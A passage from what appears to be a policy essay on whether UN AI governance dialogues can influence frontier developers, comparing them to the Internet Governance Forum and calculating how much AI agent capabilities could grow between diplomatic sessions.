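A treaty would not bind American or Chinese developers unless their governments joined it. The nearest IGF precedent, the end of US oversight of the internet's domain name system, gives little reason for optimism, because the US acted mainly for reasons unrelated to the IGF. The US would give up much more by restricting its AI developers while competing with China than it did by ending that oversight. The IGF's failure to reduce internet shutdowns may be a better guide to how governments respond when restraint means giving up something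 they value highly.

Europe and California are more promising targets. Both already regulate the largest developers, and neither needs China's consent to change its rules. A European official or Californian legislator could take a definition or a test from the UN dialogue in New York and put it into law, much as a Brazilian parliamentarian drew on debates at the IGF in Berlin. Researchers could then trace the law's wording back to the dialogue. Changing the law would still depend on domestic politics, where the developers have far more lobbyists than the UN does.

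### Years and months

The changes that supporters credit to the IGF came between four and twelve years after the first discussions. Frontier developers work much faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). By comparison, the AI Dialogue's two sessions are ten months apart.

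The Scientific Panel's estimate that AI agents' software tasks double in length every four to seven months gives a way to compare the two speeds. If that pace continued, the growth over any period would be:

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, between the two sessions | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 4 years, the shortest interval at the IGF | 116 times | 4,096 times |

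The trend may not last four years, and the danger an agent poses does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. But even at the slower rate, the models that governments discuss in New York will be able to complete tasks almost three times as long as the models they discussed in Geneva could.

Binding law can be slow too. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Only the American export controls worked within days, and they relied on powers the government already had.

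Slow work is therefore more useful when its results can last through many model releases, such as a definition of an incident, a list of officials to call or a group of trained testers. A limit based on what models could do in May 2027 might be out of date before any regulator adopted it.
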